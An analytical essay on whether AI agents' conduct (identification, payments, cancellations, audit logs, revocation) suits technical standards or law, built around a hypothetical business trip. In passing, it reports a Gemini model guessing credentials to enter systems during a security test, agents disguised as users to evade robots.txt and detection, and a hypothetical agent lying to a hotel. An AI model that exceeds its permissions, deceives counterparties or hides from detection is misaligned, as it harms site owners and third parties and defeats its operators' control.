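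Anonymous operators are even harder to regulate, because a regulator has nobody to fine. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand and found only 38 came from hosting providers. The rest came from networks where ordinary people might be browsing, and the researchers could attribute them to xAI only because they had planted a tag in each web address. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) proposes to recognise agents from traces in their traffic and behaviour instead, and cites Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity had evaded robots.txt by posing as ordinary users. Operators that know about such methods can try to change their behaviour to avoid detection.

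A law requiring agents to sign their requests would mainly affect companies that regulators can find and that have something to lose. Websites could then refuse unsigned agents with more confidence, since reputable companies would all be signing. Someone who runs an open model at home and disguises it as a person using a browser would still run little risk of a fine.

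## Which aspects of agent conduct suit standards and which need law

A law requiring signatures would miss most people who run disguised agents at home. Operators don't need a law to make them publish their keys in the same place, because websites couldn't find the keys otherwise. Both rules concern how agents identify themselves, but only the first depends on enforcement. It therefore makes more sense to choose a venue separately for each part of agent conduct, by asking what would make anyone follow a rule about it.

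### Four questions

A standards body can publish a rule but can't punish anyone for breaking it, so the rule works only if companies have some other reason to follow it. Four questions help determine whether they do.

When all parties gain by doing the same thing, as with a shared format, the rule holds without enforcement and a statute would add little. But a company that can save money by breaking a rule, such as a limit on how many pages its agent reads, needs some pressure to comply.

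Whether a rule suits a standard depends partly on whether software can check compliance from outside the agent. The easiest way to enforce a rule is for the other party to refuse to deal with agents that break it. A busy website receives too many requests for a person to judge each one, so it can refuse them only on grounds that software can test. Software can check a signature almost instantly, but it can't determine from a request whether the agent chose a hotel because the agent's maker earns a commission there.

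Refusing a message mainly protects the party that refuses it, so it does little for people outside the exchange who may be harmed. If an agent sends a hotel the passport details of a colleague who isn't travelling, the hotel has little reason to reject the message, and the colleague never sees it.

Whether an agent's conduct needs law depends partly on whether anyone will need a remedy afterwards. Blocking an agent prevents its next bad booking but doesn't refund the last one. If the other side refuses to pay, the injured party needs a court or regulator that can order payment, or a contract that a court would enforce.

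A voluntary standard suits a rule that everyone gains by following. It can also work if whoever would be harmed by a breach can detect it by machine and needs no remedy beyond refusing to deal with the violator. Other rules need law, although the law can often cite a standard for the part that machines can check.

Earlier disputes fit this sorting fairly well. Search engines followed robots.txt for decades without a legal duty, because they needed the sites' pages and sent readers in return. Companies that fetch pages to write AI answers have less to offer the sites, and some no longer follow the file. Honoring Do Not Track would have meant giving up revenue, and advertisers mostly ignored it. Global Privacy Control had some effect once California gave it legal force. The questions came partly from these cases, though, so the cases are not an independent test of them.

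Which conduct needs law can also change. Until operators began signing requests, a website had no reliable way to check which company had sent an agent. Engineers have made this checkable, so some conduct can now be handled without law.

### What the engineering bodies leave out

Engineers have set some of the same limits in their own charters. The IETF's charter for Web Bot Auth excludes a vocabulary for bots' intentions, any tracking or scoring of their reputations, authentication of the end user behind an agent, and methods of spotting bots that choose not to take part.

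A field for declaring an agent's intentions would be unreliable, since the operators of the worst agents would be the least likely to fill it in honestly. Steven Bellovin published a joke RFC with the same flaw on 1 April 2003. It required attackers to set one bit in every internet packet to 1, and everybody else to set it to 0, so that firewalls could discard the malicious packets. Reputation scores raise a different problem. Whoever kept them could shut a company out of much of the web, and the IETF's appeals process covers only the IETF's own decisions, not disputes between websites and bots.

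The charter on the IETF's page for its AI Preferences group excludes enforcement, auditing, registries of preferences, and protocols for authenticating or authorising crawlers. In December 2024, before the group existed, Paul Wouters, a member of the IETF's steering group, blocked a draft that excluded authorising crawlers but named robots.txt as something to build on. IETF's *AI Preferences* (2024) records his objection that robots.txt "is explicitly about authorization". RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, states the opposite. The approved charter excludes only "application layer protocols" for authorising crawlers, which leaves room for robots.txt.

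RFC 9309 treats a robots.txt file as a request, and a company that ignores a request looks less like a trespasser than one that ignores a refusal of permission. How a court should treat a company that ignores the file is a separate question, and APNIC's *IETF setting standards for AI preferences* (2025) explains that the IETF takes no position on the legal questions about AI and content. It adds that publishers who lose confidence in the current signals resort to blocking IP addresses.

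The draft charter for agent protocols left out more. According to the IETF's slides for the July 2026 session, the group would not standardise how agents behave, decide or plan. Nor would it work on "AI agent behavioral security", such as preventing a model from hallucinating (presenting false statements as true). The draft did allow work on limiting the damage through a protocol step that asks the user to confirm an action.

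Altanai Bisht objected in Vienna to excluding behavioural security altogether. According to the IETF's minutes, Bisht did not expect the group to solve deepfakes, but wanted the protocol to carry audit signals that would help applications detect fake calls and synthetic media. The objection seems right, because a machine can read a signal even if it can't judge the conduct behind it. The charter could have excluded the conduct and still allowed the signals.

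These exclusions are only partial evidence about what standards can do, because groups also narrow their charters in order to finish, and other IETF groups cover some of the excluded subjects. The OAuth group, for example, handles users' permissions, and another group handles discovery. But none of these charters assigns the task of judging an agent's intentions, reputation or behaviour.

### A business trip from search to audit

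Suppose Ana, who sells machine parts for a firm in Lyon, asks an agent to arrange visits to customers in Lisbon, Porto and Madrid in one week for under 2,000 euros.

Ana's agent first has to find companies that sell flights and rooms, and learn how to exchange messages with their systems. Everyone gains from a common method, so this work suits the IETF. Its discovery group has not yet finished a protocol, and the one it plans will serve only parties that already trust each other. For now, the agent would use a search engine, connections its maker has set up, or an industry format.

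How the agent chooses among the hotels it finds is a matter for law, because a hotel may pay to come first and neither Ana nor a rival hotel can see that. Since 2022, EU consumer law has banned search results that hide paid placement, but it probably wouldn't help Ana, because somebody who books for work is not a consumer under EU law.

When the agent reaches an airline's website, it should identify itself. The airline and any honest operator both benefit from a single format for this, so setting it is a job for the Web Bot Auth group. The group's charter called for the technique to reach the steering group in April 2026, but the group adopted its main text only in September. In *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for organisations that expect visits from agents, Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital writes that some cloud agents already sign their traffic. Other agents work inside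 the customer's own browser or app, where the airline may be unable to distinguish them from the customer.

The airline then needs proof that Ana agreed to the purchase. This also suits a standard, because software can check a token and the airline can refuse an agent that has none. OAuth already provides such tokens for ordinary applications. The additions for agents are less settled, and Flanagan warns that a proposal the OAuth group discusses is not yet a standard. A token can't settle whether Ana was allowed to spend her employer's money, which depends on agency law and the firm's own rules.

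The airline may have terms for what agents do on its site. Wolfgang Wimmer's W3C community group, A2WF, wants websites to publish these terms in a file called siteai.json. In the group's first draft, a site lists actions such as searching, booking, cancelling an order and requesting a refund. For each one it states whether agents may do it, how many requests a minute the site accepts, and whether a human must confirm. An agent that conforms to the draft must fetch the file before doing anything except reading pages, and must treat "not allowed" as a prohibition.

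The format is a reasonable subject for a standard, but obedience to the file is less so. An agent that ignores a limit of ten requests a minute finishes sooner, and the draft relies mainly on voluntary compliance. The airline can refuse an agent that identifies itself, but can do much less about one that looks like Ana. The draft suggests that American anti-hacking law backs up such policies, which is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's August ruling for Perplexity. It also presents the file as support for the AI Act's disclosure duty, but the Act requires companies to inform people, not websites.

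A file format also cannot settle whether a site's terms are fair. The draft's section on data extraction disallows automated tracking of price changes unless the site chooses otherwise. Ana may reasonably want her agent to watch a fare for a week in case it falls, but this would break that default. A competition authority or a legislature is better placed to decide whether a large airline may forbid such tracking.

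The A2WF group has made little progress. Wimmer (2026) told members on 30 April that the group had twelve participants from five organisations and that the first draft was out. The group held its first call on 27 May. W3C's archive of the group's mailing list holds three messages for June, all about the notes of that call, and one for September, a workshop notice. No chartered W3C working group has taken up the draft.

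Suppose an AI agent calls a guesthouse in Porto that takes bookings only by phone. The agent's maker may gain by concealing that the caller is software, because some clerks would hang up if they knew. The clerk has no machine to check the call and isn't party to any protocol, so a rule requiring disclosure has to come from law, in this case Article 50 of the EU's AI Act.

Standards suit the format of an agent's payment messages, while deciding who bears a loss needs law. Shops, banks and agents all need to use the same format, and companies are writing these formats faster than the IETF or the W3C. In September 2025 Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol the same month.

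The law determines who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Under EU rules, a bank must usually get the customer's approval for an online payment, and that approval must be for a specific amount and payee. A general permission to spend up to 2,000 euros at whichever hotels the agent finds fits these rules badly, so Ana may have to approve each payment on her phone. The bank must normally refund a payment that a thief makes with Ana's card, but if her own agent pays for the wrong hotel, she will find it much harder to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

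By requiring confirmation, a protocol can make it less likely that the agent books the Lisbon hotel for the wrong week. Loosemore recommends that services ask the customer again before anything unusual or irreversible, set spending caps, issue receipts and offer a way to undo actions. These measures protect a service even when it can't tell whether a person or an agent is acting. But if Ana confirms without noticing the date, she can get her money back only under the hotel's terms or the law.

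Legislatures sometimes make an agent's mistaken booking easy to undo. Airlines flying to or from the United States, unlike hotels in Lisbon, must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the customer books at least a week before departure. Nobody has to prove who made the mistake, so the rule works equally well when an agent made it.

Ana then decides to skip Madrid. Proponents of the IETF's agent protocol used nearly the same case in Vienna, with a user who cuts a trip from three cities to two. Their slides list what the other agents would have to work out, including which flights and hotels were already booked, whether anyone had paid, and whether refunds were due. Some of these agents belong to different companies, so a common way to send "cancel the hotel, keep the flight" would help all of them. The proposed session protocol was meant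 to provide one, but nobody has finished it.

A standard message can carry Ana's request for a refund but can't make the hotel agree to it. Under the A2WF draft, a site could let agents book but forbid them to cancel. Sites have a financial reason to do this, since some customers would give up on canceling. Since June 2026, EU law has addressed a similar problem for people by requiring businesses that sell online to provide a withdrawal function wherever a consumer has the right to withdraw from the contract. A legislature could likewise require any site that lets agents book to let them cancel.

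Finally, Ana's firm wants to know why the trip cost 2,400 euros. It would need a record connecting her request, the permissions and each booking, and Kühlewind wants AUDIT to fill that gap. The draft architecture on the IETF's site lists financial transactions by agents as one use. Several existing tools cover parts of such a record. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Notation for the Human-Agent Symphony* describes one called CHAP, a protocol that records people's approvals, corrections and handovers so that others can check them later.

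No common format covers the whole chain, and a company that expects a claim against it may prefer not to keep a record. The AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an AI travel agent of this kind would not normally count as high-risk. The IETF is well suited to defining a format for the record, but it would take a law to make companies keep one.

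### Conduct with no wire format

Protocols specify wire formats, the exact arrangement of data that one computer sends to another, and the receiving software can reject a message that doesn't match. This check doesn't catch some of the most serious things an agent can do, because the messages they produce are correctly formatted.

Suppose Ana's agent falsely tells a hotel that she is a civil servant in order to get a government rate. A protocol can ensure that the claim arrives intact and prove which agent sent it. The hotel could also demand a signed digital credential from Ana's supposed employer, which would stop this lie. But the agent might instead claim that a rival hotel had offered a lower price, and nobody issues credentials for that. A protocol can therefore supply evidence of a lie, and sometimes prevent one, but it has no general way to reject false statements.

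Discrimination is even harder to see in a single exchange. In an experiment that began in 2015, Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent booking requests, identical except for the guests' names, to about 6,400 Airbnb hosts in five American cities. Hosts accepted about 50 per cent of requests from guests with distinctively white names and 42 per cent from guests with distinctively African American names. No single refusal showed discrimination, and a hotel's booking agent could discriminate in the same way while sending flawless messages. Common record formats would make such tests easier for auditors to run, but the prohibition has to come from law, such as the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars hotels from discriminating by race.

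Dangerous assistance is hard to prevent through standards because both parties want the exchange. If someone asks an agent to help write software that shuts down a hospital's computers, the person and the agent may both follow every protocol they use. The hospital isn't part of the conversation, so it can't block anything until the attack arrives. The encryption that protects ordinary users' privacy also hides the request from everyone but the company that runs the agent. A legislature can require that company to prevent and report such assistance, and can punish the attacker.

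An agent may also act against its operator's instructions. A protocol can help if the forbidden action requires permission from another system. If Ana's firm issues the agent a token for bookings only, the firm's payroll system will reject the token. The limit fails if the agent finds another way in, as Google's Gemini model did when it guessed credentials during a security test. The companies whose systems it entered could not have checked whether it was obeying Google, because they had no way of knowing its instructions. Stronger authentication might have kept it out. The remaining questions, such as who must report the intrusion and who pays for it, are legal.

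The case for using standards even here is that a standard need not be a protocol. The W3C's accessibility guidelines require a useful text description for each meaningful image, and a person often has to judge whether the description is useful. Engineers could write similar guidelines for honesty in agents, and human auditors could test whether agents follow them. The W3C's draft duties for user agents are a start. AI companies also train models to follow written principles, which probably prevents more lies than a statute does because training affects the model before it answers.

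This is a good argument for such standards, but it doesn't show that they would be enough. A company sometimes loses customers when its agent is honest or refuses a request, and outsiders can't compare one company's training with another's. Many public bodies follow the accessibility guidelines because a law relies on them. Conduct guidelines for agents would probably need similar legal backing.

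### Identification, logging and revocation

For three kinds of conduct, engineers can write a standard format, but there is dispute over whether the law should require anyone to use it.

American phone companies faced this question over identification, because callers could easily fake the number shown on the recipient's phone. The IETF wrote a protocol called STIR that lets phone companies sign the number. In 2019 Congress told the telecoms regulator to require it, and large companies had to comply by June 2021. The law probably spread the protocol much faster than voluntary adoption would have. But robocalls continued, some of them with valid signatures, because a signature verifies only the number, not the caller's honesty.

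Websites could produce much the same result without a law by refusing agents that don't sign. Legislators would then not have to decide when an archive, a researcher or a dissident may stay anonymous, which is a strong reason to leave the reading of public pages to voluntary signatures. That reason is weaker when an agent acts inside a customer's account, as Perplexity's did on Amazon, because the shop sees what looks like an ordinary logged-in customer and can't tell there is an agent to refuse. A legal duty would add most in such cases, and legislators could limit it to companies that supply agents.

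A law that makes agents identify themselves would also help large shops exclude them. PPC Land (2026) notes that Amazon and Shopify together control more than half of the American e-commerce market and have reportedly blocked AI agents. Legislators who pass such a law should at least consider when a dominant shop may turn agents away for identifying themselves.

A company's own logs may hurt it in court, which is a good reason to make logging a legal duty. The best objection is Flanagan's worry about privacy, since a complete record would reveal why Ana travelled as well as what she bought. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's calls, partly because it covered people with no link to crime. A rule for agents would be more likely to survive in court if it covered only consequential actions, such as payments, and required a record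 of the permission and the result but not the reasons for the trip.

A log is also of little use if nobody can tell who is responsible for the agent. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out in Vienna that sessions end and credentials expire, so neither identifies a lasting owner. Thomas Hardjono asked in the chat whether the proposed framework would include a way to record ownership for legal liability. A protocol could carry the owner's name, but only a public authority can require an owner to register and keep the entry accurate, as it does for companies and cars.

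Revocation means withdrawing a permission. If Ana stops trusting her agent, she wants every hotel and subagent to stop accepting its tokens. Most of this suits a standard, because a machine can test whether a service still accepts a revoked token, and the company running the service has its own reasons to reject one. The IETF published a way to revoke OAuth tokens in 2013. Agents make revocation harder, because subagents at other companies may hold copies of the permission. Pamela Dingle said in Vienna that a session is easy to start but hard to revoke, especially if the agent is no longer available. Tokens that expire within minutes limit the damage without anyone having to find all the copies.

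There are two reasons to give law a larger part. First, a company that profits from access may make it tedious to withdraw. EU data protection law already requires that withdrawing consent to the use of personal data be as easy as giving it, and legislators could extend that principle to agents' permissions. Second, law can settle who bears the loss if a hotel accepts a booking a few minutes after Ana revokes the permission. In American agency law, an outsider can generally rely on an agent's apparent authority for as long as it is reasonable to believe the agent has that authority. A standard could help a court apply this rule by setting how quickly services must check for revoked tokens.

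The table applies the four questions to each part of agents' conduct. Where an entry lists both standards and law, the standard covers the format and the law covers the duty or the loss.

| Aspect of conduct | Who gains by breaking the rule | Can a machine check it from outside? | Does harm reach outsiders? | Is a remedy needed? | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format for discovery | Almost nobody | Yes | Rarely | No | Standard |
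| Ranking of hotels or shops | Makers paid for placement | No | Yes, rival sellers | Yes | Law |
| Format for identification | Almost nobody | Yes | Rarely | No | Standard |
| Duty to identify the agent to a website | Operators that expect to be blocked | Only if the agent signs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Standard for public pages; law for agents inside customers' accounts |
| Proof of the user's authority | Thieves and careless operators | Yes | Sometimes | If the check fails | Standard |
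| Obeying a site's terms | Operators in a hurry | Partly | Sometimes, other visitors | Sometimes | Standard for stating the terms; law for which terms are fair |
| Telling a person that the caller is an AI | Makers whose calls clerks would reject | No | Yes, the clerk | Sometimes | Law |
| Payment | Whoever can shift the loss | The message, yes | Sometimes | Yes | Both |
| Wrong booking | Sellers that keep the money | No | Rarely | Yes | Law, with confirmation steps from standards |
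| Cancellation and refund | Sellers that keep the money | The message, yes | Rarely | Yes | Both |
| Revoking permission | Companies that profit from access | Yes, by trying the old token | Rarely | Sometimes | Mostly standard |
| Audit record | Companies that expect a claim | Only if they disclose it | Yes | Yes | Both |
| Deception | The agent's maker or user | Rarely | Often | Yes | Law |
| Discrimination | Sellers that profit from it or save effort | Only by comparing many cases | Yes | Yes | Law |
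| Dangerous assistance | The user, and makers that skimp on safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Law |
| Acting against the operator's instructions | Makers that skimp on testing | Only where another system enforces a limit | Often | Yes | Law, with permission limits from standards |
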